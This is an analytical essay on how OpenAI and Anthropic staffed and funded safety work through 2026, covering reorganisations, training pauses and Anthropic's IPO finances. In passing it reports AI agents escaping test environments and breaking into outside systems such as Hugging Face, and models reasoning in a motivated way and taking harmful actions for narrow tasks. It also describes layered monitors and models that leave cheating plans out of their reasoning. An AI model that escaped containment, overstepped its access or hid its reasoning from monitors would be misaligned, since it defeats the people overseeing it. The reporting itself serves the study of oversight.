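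The reorganisation of July 2026 affected far more people. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose role expanded to vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. In a memo obtained by WIRED, Chen attributed the change to increasing demands on safety, because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them in shorter cycles.

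That is a reasonable argument for putting safety specialists next to the people who train the models. A separate team that sees a model only when it is nearly finished has little time to change it, especially if the next one is a few weeks away. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, defended the similar move of 2024, though he granted that critics had good reason to doubt it would give safety enough priority. But the specialists lose independence. An executive responsible for both research and safety has to settle conflicts between them privately, and each deadline is a reason to postpone work that doesn't help with the current release.

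### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed measures to prevent it. Its leadership had already been unstable. After an earlier head stepped down in 2025, a spokesperson described Sandhini Agarwal, who led an internal safety advisory group, as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Agarwal left the company in July 2026. By then Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic that February, was leading Preparedness.

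In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for preparing for catastrophic AI risks at the end of July, as part of streamlining before a planned share offering. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Senior staff in existing teams had reportedly taken over separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman as saying the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

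OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain as head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added, apparently based on information from the company, that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team.

The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest. Both describe senior specialists in charge of separate risks, and Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI doesn't dispute that arrangement. Neither account describes the work as ending. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the risks of self-improving AI.

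Nobody seems to have lost a job either. Constantin said so even in her original article, which accepted the Financial Times report without question. Engadget first referred to "staff cuts" and later apologised for inaccurate information.

The two sides still dispute whether the specialists form a team. The disagreement is partly about wording, but it has practical consequences. A single group that assesses every catastrophic risk can notice when a model is slightly worrying in three areas at once, and it can defend its own budget. Specialists in separate teams may be closer to the product but have to compete for money within each team. By OpenAI's account, Jain can still combine the specialists' findings. The number of people doing this work before and after July would be more informative than either side's description.

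A simpler organisation chart and faster releases are more plausible motives for streamlining before a share offering than cost-cutting, because the savings would be small. If Preparedness had 50 specialists who each cost $1 million a year (both numbers are invented, and probably high), closing it outright would have saved $50 million a year, about 0.1% of OpenAI's annual revenue at the August rate.

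### Revenue at the time of each change

| Date | Change | Staff affected | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment dissolved | About 25 reassigned | Growing from a low base after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness absorbed | Not reported | Still growing |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment disbanded | 7 transferred | About $24 billion a year at the end of 2025 |
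| July 2026 | Safety teams put under research; Preparedness reorganised or disbanded | No reported layoffs | About $40 billion a year by August |

The last two figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) attributes them to people familiar with the matter.

Revenue growth didn't protect these teams, which worked on OpenAI's most distant problems, but the company may well have spent more on safety each year while closing them. Olson roughly estimates that OpenAI has about 200 full-time safety staff in 2026, many times the size of Superalignment. Even if half the difference comes from how safety staff are defined, the total has probably increased since 2024.

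OpenAI was also under more pressure in 2026 than its growth suggests. Much of that growth followed the release of GPT-5.6 in July, after Mission Alignment had closed and at about the time the safety teams moved under research. Anthropic, meanwhile, had gone from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May. OpenAI wasn't close to a stall. Even if half of its extra $16 billion came after the release, its run rate had already risen by a third in about six months. But it was losing ground to a rival, and managers under that pressure may treat research with no near-term use much as they would if sales were flat. If growth paused at only one lab, that lab would fall behind even faster.

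Growth can also make compute harder for safety teams to get. When customers want more than a lab can supply, any chip used for alignment research could be serving them instead. A revenue stall that left chips idle would ease that competition, so the refusals Superalignment met while revenue was growing are a poor guide to how much compute a safety team would get if growth stopped.

### A cut, a move or a lost competition for compute

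The reports support different explanations for different teams. Superalignment fits the third best, because executives were refusing it compute months before they dissolved it. Dataconomy reported that the teams behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and DALL-E, its image generator, also worked with limited resources, and that OpenAI had wound down several projects outside language models. It traced this change to a "code red" memo that Altman sent in December 2025. OpenAI later dropped Sora. The company seems to have restricted resources for work that didn't serve its main product, including video and alignment research on future models.

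The Preparedness change looks like a reassignment of specialists on either side's account. The two policy teams are harder to classify because OpenAI kept many of the people but may not have continued their work. If a policy researcher joins a product team and spends the next year on product questions, the company has cut policy research without reducing its headcount.

Three figures would help to tell these explanations apart.

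| Figure | If OpenAI cut safety work | If it moved specialists | If safety lost out on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff, counted by what they do | Falls and stays down | Stays level | Stays level until people resign |
| Compute per safety researcher | Could go either way | Similar to that of their new colleagues | Falls before the team closes |
| Share of compute requests approved | Little change for those who remain | Close to the rate for product teams | Well below the rate for product teams |

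The staff count has to be taken about a year after a reorganisation, because a reassigned researcher is still a safety researcher on the first day. For Superalignment, the most useful fact would be what its last 25 members were working on in May 2025. The approval rate needs to be compared with the rates for other research groups. If executives also turned down half of the video team's requests, safety was at a disadvantage because its work was far from the product. If they approved nearly all of the video team's requests, OpenAI gave safety a lower priority than video. OpenAI could publish all of this as percentages without revealing how much compute it owns.

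David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in autumn 2026, doubts that resources are the main constraint on alignment. In an interview quoted in the newsletter thezvi, he called alignment a science problem and said, "It's not that we haven't got the resources". He thinks researchers don't yet know how to solve it. This seems to contradict Leike's complaint of 2024, but both could be right, because a team's main shortage can change from chips for experiments to good ideas. Robinson may also have seen few of the alignment researchers' unmet requests, since his job was reporting on models before release. If he is right, a bigger budget would produce less progress than its supporters hope, but a cut would still do harm because scientific research also takes people and time.

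### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, while it had much of its training paused, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In its full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

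The researchers dispute OpenAI's reasons for firing them. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property and wrote that he believes the three were fired "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests ..." (quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Global News, 2026).

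Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, but the question of money doesn't depend on it, because neither side mentions cost. OpenAI had earlier dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on it, over alleged leaks in April 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Both episodes were disciplinary, so neither should be counted as a budget cut.

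The dismissals could still affect the safety budget indirectly. Korbak fears that OpenAI will use them as a pretext to pull back from METR, and employees who see colleagues dismissed after working with outside evaluators may become more cautious. OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and will announce details within weeks. It will be easier to check whether OpenAI signs those contracts, and how much access they give the assessors, than to establish anyone's motives.

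## OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026: what paused training did to safety staffing

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training, testing or releases, and both moved people or compute to safety work. This period, which included the October dismissals, is the closest thing so far to a test of how a lab treats its safety budget when it pauses. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents behind most of these pauses, in which the companies' models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies kept selling models throughout, and their revenue rose fast.

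### What OpenAI stopped

In an 18 August post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". For two weeks, it had stopped training models it intended to release with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through repeated attempts and rewards. It used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra* reports that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

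The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month. (Inference means running a trained model.) The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident additional safeguards were in place. Days later, OpenAI also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Unlike pausing training, holding back a release means giving up sales without freeing any of the compute used to train models.

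At least part of the September pause had probably ended within eight weeks. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was having teams of its strongest models try to break out of its test environments to check that the environments were secure. Under new rules described in the post, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI now also prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

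OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. The requirements could protect safety work longer than any of the pauses did, as long as the company keeps developing new models to review.

### Where OpenAI's compute went

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that 5% to 10% of compute had moved from training new models to safety. How much this added depends on whether he meant a share of research compute or of all compute. Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of compute, uses 50 for research, and had been giving safety 3 of those 50, which is the 6% share that Anthropic gave in July. The move would add 2.5 to 5 units if Chen meant research compute, or 5 to 10 if he meant all compute. Safety would then have between just under two and just over four times as much compute as before.

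That would be a large expansion in a few months. Even 5% is well above the 1 to 2% that Superalignment reportedly received, although the two figures may be percentages of different totals.

However, much of the extra compute may have gone to monitoring. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's own estimate of that overhead. For every 100 units of compute OpenAI uses to run a monitored model, it uses roughly another 20 to monitor it, though the amount varies a lot with the type of work. As Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains, this doesn't mean OpenAI is giving a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. The figure is also easy to confuse with the 20% of its compute that OpenAI once promised to Superalignment.

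The monitoring starts with detectors that use little compute and check the model's internal activity as it produces each token, which is a word or part of a word. When they find something suspicious, they pass the case to AI agents, which can pass it to more capable ones. In August OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning and for evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra, the model that had shown notable skill at hacking.

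By a rough calculation, monitoring alone could account for Chen's entire range. If a quarter of the compute he was referring to went to monitored work, monitoring would use 5% of the total. If half did, it would use 10%. There is no direct evidence that monitoring accounts for the range, but these proportions are plausible because reinforcement learning consists largely of running models.

In that case OpenAI would have expanded its safeguards considerably without adding compute for alignment research. The extra spending, like Anthropic's monitoring bill, would shrink along with training in a longer pause.

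Some work on monitoring is closer to alignment research. OpenAI measures "monitorability", or how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and studies what affects it. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out. Findings about why models write down or omit such plans would be useful even if training stopped for years.

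### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic halted less of its work than OpenAI that summer. Constantin reported on 19 August that the company saw no need to pause, though it had halted some of its riskier work. It suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and its own tests briefly, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It also closed its high-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Most were running again by 31 August, but some stayed closed until staff had checked them by hand or updated the program that monitors for escape attempts, as *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026) reports.

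In the same period Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is about 5% of the roughly 3,000 people who worked there in May. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says the engineers would focus primarily on security and describes the move as a secondment, which implies that they will return to their old jobs.

According to ITPro, Anthropic was blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, tightening identity checks on internal services, retiring old services and reducing the number of accounts that could reach model weights or customer data. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone who steals them has the model. These are steps a bank might also take after a break-in, and they make the company safer but do little to change how its models behave.

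Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment issues, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company also planned changes to its models, but it assigned the 150 engineers mainly to security. This was sensible, because a product engineer can close a gap in a network within days, whereas no one has a reliable method for training motivated reasoning out of a model. The assignment also suggests that a lab will send people to security when it has to move them quickly.

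### The delayed training run

Anthropic's larger decision came on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed rules for frontier AI and described steps Anthropic was already taking. The company had postponed its next model's pre-training, the initial and usually longest stage of training, from November to January. The delay was to last at least six weeks, and longer if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

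A week earlier, the company told Axios that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The two statements probably describe the same delay.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of the staff moves. Dozens of technical employees, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, had already switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were joining them, including some senior technical team leaders. These people are better suited to alignment research than product engineers because they know how the models are made. Losing a team leader also sets back a company's main project more than losing a junior engineer, so including team leaders makes the transfer more credible.

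Anthropic also postponed some launches while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and delayed full internal use of one advanced model to test it further, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Research and development continued on a smaller scale, so some of the chips meant for the delayed run may have gone to ordinary capability experiments.

The company also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build stronger ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, with an exemption for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If a lab produced a much stronger model every four months, a 14-day wait would apply about 12% of the time, and a 60-to-90-day wait would apply 50% to 75% of the time. During the longer wait, safety researchers would be the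 only AI developers in the company allowed to use the newest model for their work. Since AI agents now do a lot of research, this access could help alignment more than a few dozen extra staff would, though it wouldn't appear in any budget.

Outside contracts grew as well. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators based inside the company, according to Amodei. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because it would expose trade secrets and be expensive and annoying to arrange.

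### How much of this was alignment research

These are the main transfers at the two companies:

| Transfer | Size | Kind of work | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | About 150 product engineers | Mainly security, also reliability and privacy | A secondment |
| Anthropic, before 30 November | Dozens of technical staff | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Unclear |
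| Anthropic, from 30 November | More than 100 technical staff | The same mixture | Unclear, part of a set of experiments |
| OpenAI, second half of 2026 | 5% to 10% of compute | Safety, probably including a lot of monitoring | Monitoring lasts as long as the work it covers |

If "dozens" means about 50, Anthropic moved around 300 people in total, a tenth of its staff in May. That is more than the roughly 170 full-time safety staff that Olson's estimates imply for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Even if her definition of safety staff is narrow, the transfers were clearly large compared with earlier safety staffing.

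Alignment's part of the total is much harder to estimate. The 150 product engineers account for little or none of it. If Anthropic divided the other 150 people evenly among alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, about 38 would have joined alignment work, or one in eight of those who moved. The even split is a guess, and the true number could be anywhere from a handful of people to half of the total.

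Even the alignment work seems closely connected to the next model. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data to make its models better aligned, and assessing whether major algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training. This work is useful, and some of it may produce general findings, but a lab needs to finish it before a particular training run and could easily drop it if no run is planned.

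The length of the assignments matters as much as the number of people. The 150 engineers would provide about 38 person-years of work if they stayed in security for three months, whereas 100 researchers who stayed in their new posts would provide 100 person-years every year. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. If the reassigned team leaders return to pre-training as soon as it starts in January, that would be evidence that their transfer was only temporary.

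All of these figures are also gross, meaning they don't subtract departures. A company has much more reason to announce that it is moving 100 people into safety than to announce how many have left. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the second half of 2026, the same period as Chen's transfer of compute.

### What made the transfers affordable

The transfers show that a lab can respond to a pause by expanding safety work within weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September for slowing capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up, and Anthropic then moved people into safety work. It is much less clear that a lab would do the same in a long pause with flat sales.

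Anthropic had plenty of money. It had joined the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. If each of the 100 technical employees costs $1 million a year (an invented figure), six weeks of their time would cost about $11.5 million, or 0.014% of what the company had just raised. Anthropic would have paid these salaries anyway, so what it really gave up was the work on new models that it put off. A growing company can hire others to catch up on that work, but a company under a hiring freeze can't replace the people it moves to safety.

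Shareholders didn't seem to object to the delay, which was short and came while Anthropic's sales were climbing. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price. Investors might well react differently to an open-ended delay if sales had stopped growing.

The pauses were also short enough that it made sense to keep everyone. A pre-training specialist with no model to pre-train is expensive, but a lab that expects to start again in January would be foolish to lay that person off in November. Moving specialists to security or alignment keeps them useful in the meantime, which may explain why so many of the people Anthropic moved came from the teams that build its models. In a two-year pause, the lab would have to decide whether to keep those specialists.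 It could retrain them as safety researchers, which some would probably welcome. It could also lay them off to save money, an option that flat revenue would make much more attractive.

A lab would also lose more ground to competitors in a longer pause. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a lab three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By that measure, a six-week delay now means losing as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Anthropic probably lost less ground than this suggests because OpenAI was also holding back a model, but a lab that paused alone for a year would not have that advantage.

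### Safety as the condition for restarting

Both companies had also made safety work a condition of resuming training. OpenAI needed additional safeguards before it restarted, and Anthropic said it would extend its delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Each week that the safety work overran delayed the next model by another week, so even a manager with no interest in safety would give the safety team more people.

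In a long pause with a similar condition, managers would still have this incentive only if they believed that more staff would bring the restart closer. That was plausible for network security, where Anthropic could find and fix more than 18,000 issues. It is less plausible for alignment problems that might take ten years to solve. A lab short of money could reasonably conclude that another 100 researchers wouldn't make enough difference, and wait for someone else to solve the problem.

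A lab whose growth stalls because of the market hasn't stopped training, so it has no restart to prepare for. OpenAI's new reviews would still protect the jobs of the people who carry them out.

### Incidents and pressure

David Robinson, the former head of OpenAI's safety reporting, argues in an essay for The Atlantic that the company mostly addresses safety problems after they emerge. Tom's Hardware summarises the essay in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The summer's events fit this description quite well. Both labs strengthened their containment and monitoring after their models had broken out, and the new work closely matched those failures.

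If safety spending follows incidents, it may fall when incidents become rarer. A long pause would probably make them rarer because labs would no longer be testing more capable models, though the models already on sale could still cause harm. The safety budget could be at risk in the second year of a pause if there have been no recent incidents and the finance department questions why the lab needs so many safety staff.

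Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence against a purely reactive explanation. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred had prompted it. He presented the company's measures as demonstrating the principles he wanted in legislation. The delay may therefore reflect both conviction and a wish to influence the law, which are hard to separate when the company believes in the law it is asking for.

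Pressure from employees was also strong. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources shortly before the announcement. According to Business Today, some employees thought the problems could still be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models altogether. Some also feared that executives would put commercial interests first. People who speak to a reporter about these fears are unlikely to be typical of the staff, but executives have to take them seriously, at least while other labs are hiring.

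Political pressure might outlast the incidents. In August CNA reported that Washington had finalised plans for voluntary cybersecurity tests and that European regulators were talking to both companies. A shared pause would presumably bring even closer supervision. If only one lab paused, regulators would have good reason to concentrate on the labs still training.

Safety budgets would then depend more on conviction, and critics disagree about how much there is. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a list of complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including $500 billion of compute deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a revision of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped its commitment to slow down or stop alone if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including delaying the Mythos model and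 filtering biological questions very aggressively. thezvi accepts that these were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Amodei considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would come to realise this, or why it would then follow through. If Anthropic did stop for that reason, existing methods would have failed to make the next model safe, so it would need more alignment research than it does now and would have to fund it without a new model to sell.

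## Anthropic's accounts: what a year without growth would leave for safety

Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October 2026 and amended three times by 17 November, lets readers estimate how long the company could pay for safety work if sales stopped growing. One year without growth would use up about a tenth of the cash it held after the offering. Later years would be much harder to fund, because the cost of the compute contracts Anthropic has signed keeps rising whether or not customers buy more.

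### Close to breaking even

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $693 million, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*. Compute cost it $8.95 billion. Income and costs were both changing quickly, as the quarterly figures show (in billions of dollars except for the last row).

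| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.39 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

The second-quarter compute figure is calculated from the $2.08 ratio in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The first-quarter column shows the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

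Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, cited Bloomberg's third-quarter figures of $16.8 billion in revenue and an 11% adjusted operating margin. A few days later Anthropic filed its own figures of $16.96 billion in revenue and a $567 million operating loss, a margin of minus 3%. Most of the difference in margin comes from a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Without that charge the margin would have been about 8%, and other adjustments presumably explain the rest.

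The net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months matters less than it appears to, because about $94 billion of it involved no cash. That part is the increase in value of notes that investors can convert into shares, which rose as Anthropic became more valuable.

Selling existing models is very profitable. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of the year Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the compute that served its customers. At least 66% of its compute spending went on training, research and internal use. So a pause should bring Anthropic large profits, if it could stop paying for the research compute.

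### About $250 billion in cash

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September. The total of $131.9 billion is in line with Mowshowitz's figure of $131 billion. Anthropic could also borrow $14.8 billion under existing credit agreements. Mowshowitz points out that the company had raised only $141 billion in total, so it had spent very little of its investors' money.

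The offering, which closed on 20 November at $83 a share, then brought in nearly as much again. The underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them, which raised the total from the $81 billion first reported to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and the selling shareholders got the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of shares privately.

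Adding these sums to the September balance gives almost $250 billion, before subtracting fees and anything Anthropic has spent since. With that much money, Anthropic wouldn't need to cut its safety team to get through a bad quarter.

### Compute bills that rise without sales

By 10 November Anthropic had committed itself to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. These are the largest contracts:

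| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | No, except on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion ($114.5 billion in the October filing) | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
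| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To mid-2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not yet delivered |

The Google, Amazon and Microsoft figures are minimums. If Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's capacity than it promised, it pays the difference at the end. Sean calculates that the three minimums, spread evenly, come to about $34 billion a year.

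Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. The remaining commitments, about three quarters of the total, have no easy exit.

Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If its sales stopped growing in January 2027, it would still be receiving and paying for chips in mid-2028 that it had ordered just before the stall, based on forecasts that assumed growth. A milder gap between costs and revenue opened in the third quarter, when compute costs rose by 77% and revenue by 47%. But part of the reason was strong demand, which exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked and led it to buy $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute.

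A stall would also make some of Anthropic's financing more expensive. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of lease payments in convertible notes that carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year. The interest compounds, so Anthropic doesn't have to pay it in cash immediately. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

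### Revenue that can leave quickly

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay according to how much they use its models. Usage-based revenue grew by $24.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and subscription revenue by $6.5 billion, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Usage therefore made up at least 73% of the nine-month total of $33.2 billion.

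A customer that pays by usage can send half of its requests to a rival's model tomorrow and halve its bill without cancelling anything, whereas a software company with annual subscriptions usually has months of warning before a customer leaves. The same flexibility helped Anthropic grow. Sacra, an investment research company, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Some of that spending must be experimental and therefore easy to stop.

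Prices can also fall while usage holds up. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. If customers had given Opus 5.5 the same tasks as before, Anthropic would have earned much less from them, so it needs usage to keep growing to hold revenue steady.

The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of nine-month revenue, but none accounted for more than 10%, so losing one of them would harm Anthropic but not bankrupt it. Customers who had been waiting for capacity could replace those who left, at least at first.

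### A stress test

This exercise assumes that sales stay at their third-quarter level for the 12 months from 1 October 2026. It is not a forecast, since fourth-quarter sales may well be higher. It also makes the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in a flat year | $67.8 billion | Four times the third quarter |
| Compute | $70.7 billion | Everything due in the year, paid in cash, with no short-term purchases on top |
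| All other costs | $22.7 billion | Four times the third quarter, without the donation charge |
| Part of other costs that moves with sales | 15% of revenue | Roughly the first-half share of partner fees and marketing, excluding compute |
| Sales in a single-lab pause | Fall by 15% each quarter | Invented; by the last quarter they are about half the starting level |
| Sales in a shared pause | Flat | Invented; no rival has a better model to offer |
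| SpaceXAI contract | Kept in a market stall, ended in a pause | Notice at the end of March saves three months at $3.1 billion |
| Cash at the start | $250 billion | September balance plus the offering |

In a market stall, Anthropic keeps the SpaceXAI capacity because it is still competing with its rivals. In a pause, it needs fewer chips, so it gives notice on that capacity as soon as it can. The last column below covers a shared pause in which suppliers also release the labs from paying for half of their research compute. It assumes research takes 66% of total compute, as in the first half of 2026. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

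| | Market stall | Single-lab pause | Shared pause, contracts unchanged | Shared pause, contracts eased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 67.8 | 45.9 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Compute | 70.7 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 47.4 |
| Other costs | 22.7 | 19.4 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| **Gap** | **25.6** | **34.9** | **16.3** | **2.3** |
| Gap as a share of cash | 10% | 14% | 7% | 1% |

Anthropic could cover any of these gaps for a year. In the market-stall scenario, though, its revenue wouldn't cover even its compute costs. It would still be almost $3 billion short if it dismissed every employee and stopped all marketing.

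The second year looks worse. After the first year's $70.7 billion, Anthropic would owe about $381 billion over the 39 months to the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year on average. If sales and other costs stayed flat, the gap would grow to about $72 billion a year and the cash would run out towards the end of 2030. Ending the SpaceXAI contract would delay this. In practice, Anthropic would cut costs, renegotiate or raise money long before then, and the safety budget would be at risk as soon as managers foresaw the cash running out.

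The estimate probably overstates the cash Anthropic would lose in the first year, because companies like this pay staff partly in shares and the Broadcom notes could cover some of the rent. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half at plus $3.9 billion, even though it made an operating loss. But the 15% quarterly fall in the single-lab pause may be too small if customers can switch in a day. Each further $10 billion of lost sales would widen the gap by about $8.5 billion, since only partner fees and marketing would fall with sales.

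In the version of the shared pause where the contracts stand, Anthropic loses $16.3 billion but has many idle chips that its safety researchers could use. Easing the contracts would nearly balance the accounts and make salaries much safer, but Anthropic would have to hand back some of those chips. Suppliers, who built data centres because of these contracts, would also have to bear the loss. Negotiators of a pause would need to settle what happens to the contracts, because an agreement that only limits training would leave the labs still paying for the chips.

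### What cutting safety would save

Anthropic doesn't publish its safety budget, so this estimate also rests on assumptions. If it employs 400 people on safety at $1 million each, it spends $0.4 billion a year on them. Both inputs are invented, and 400 is deliberately higher than outside counts. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue per employee of $6.6 million, which implies a workforce of roughly 5,300, so 400 people would be about 7% of staff.

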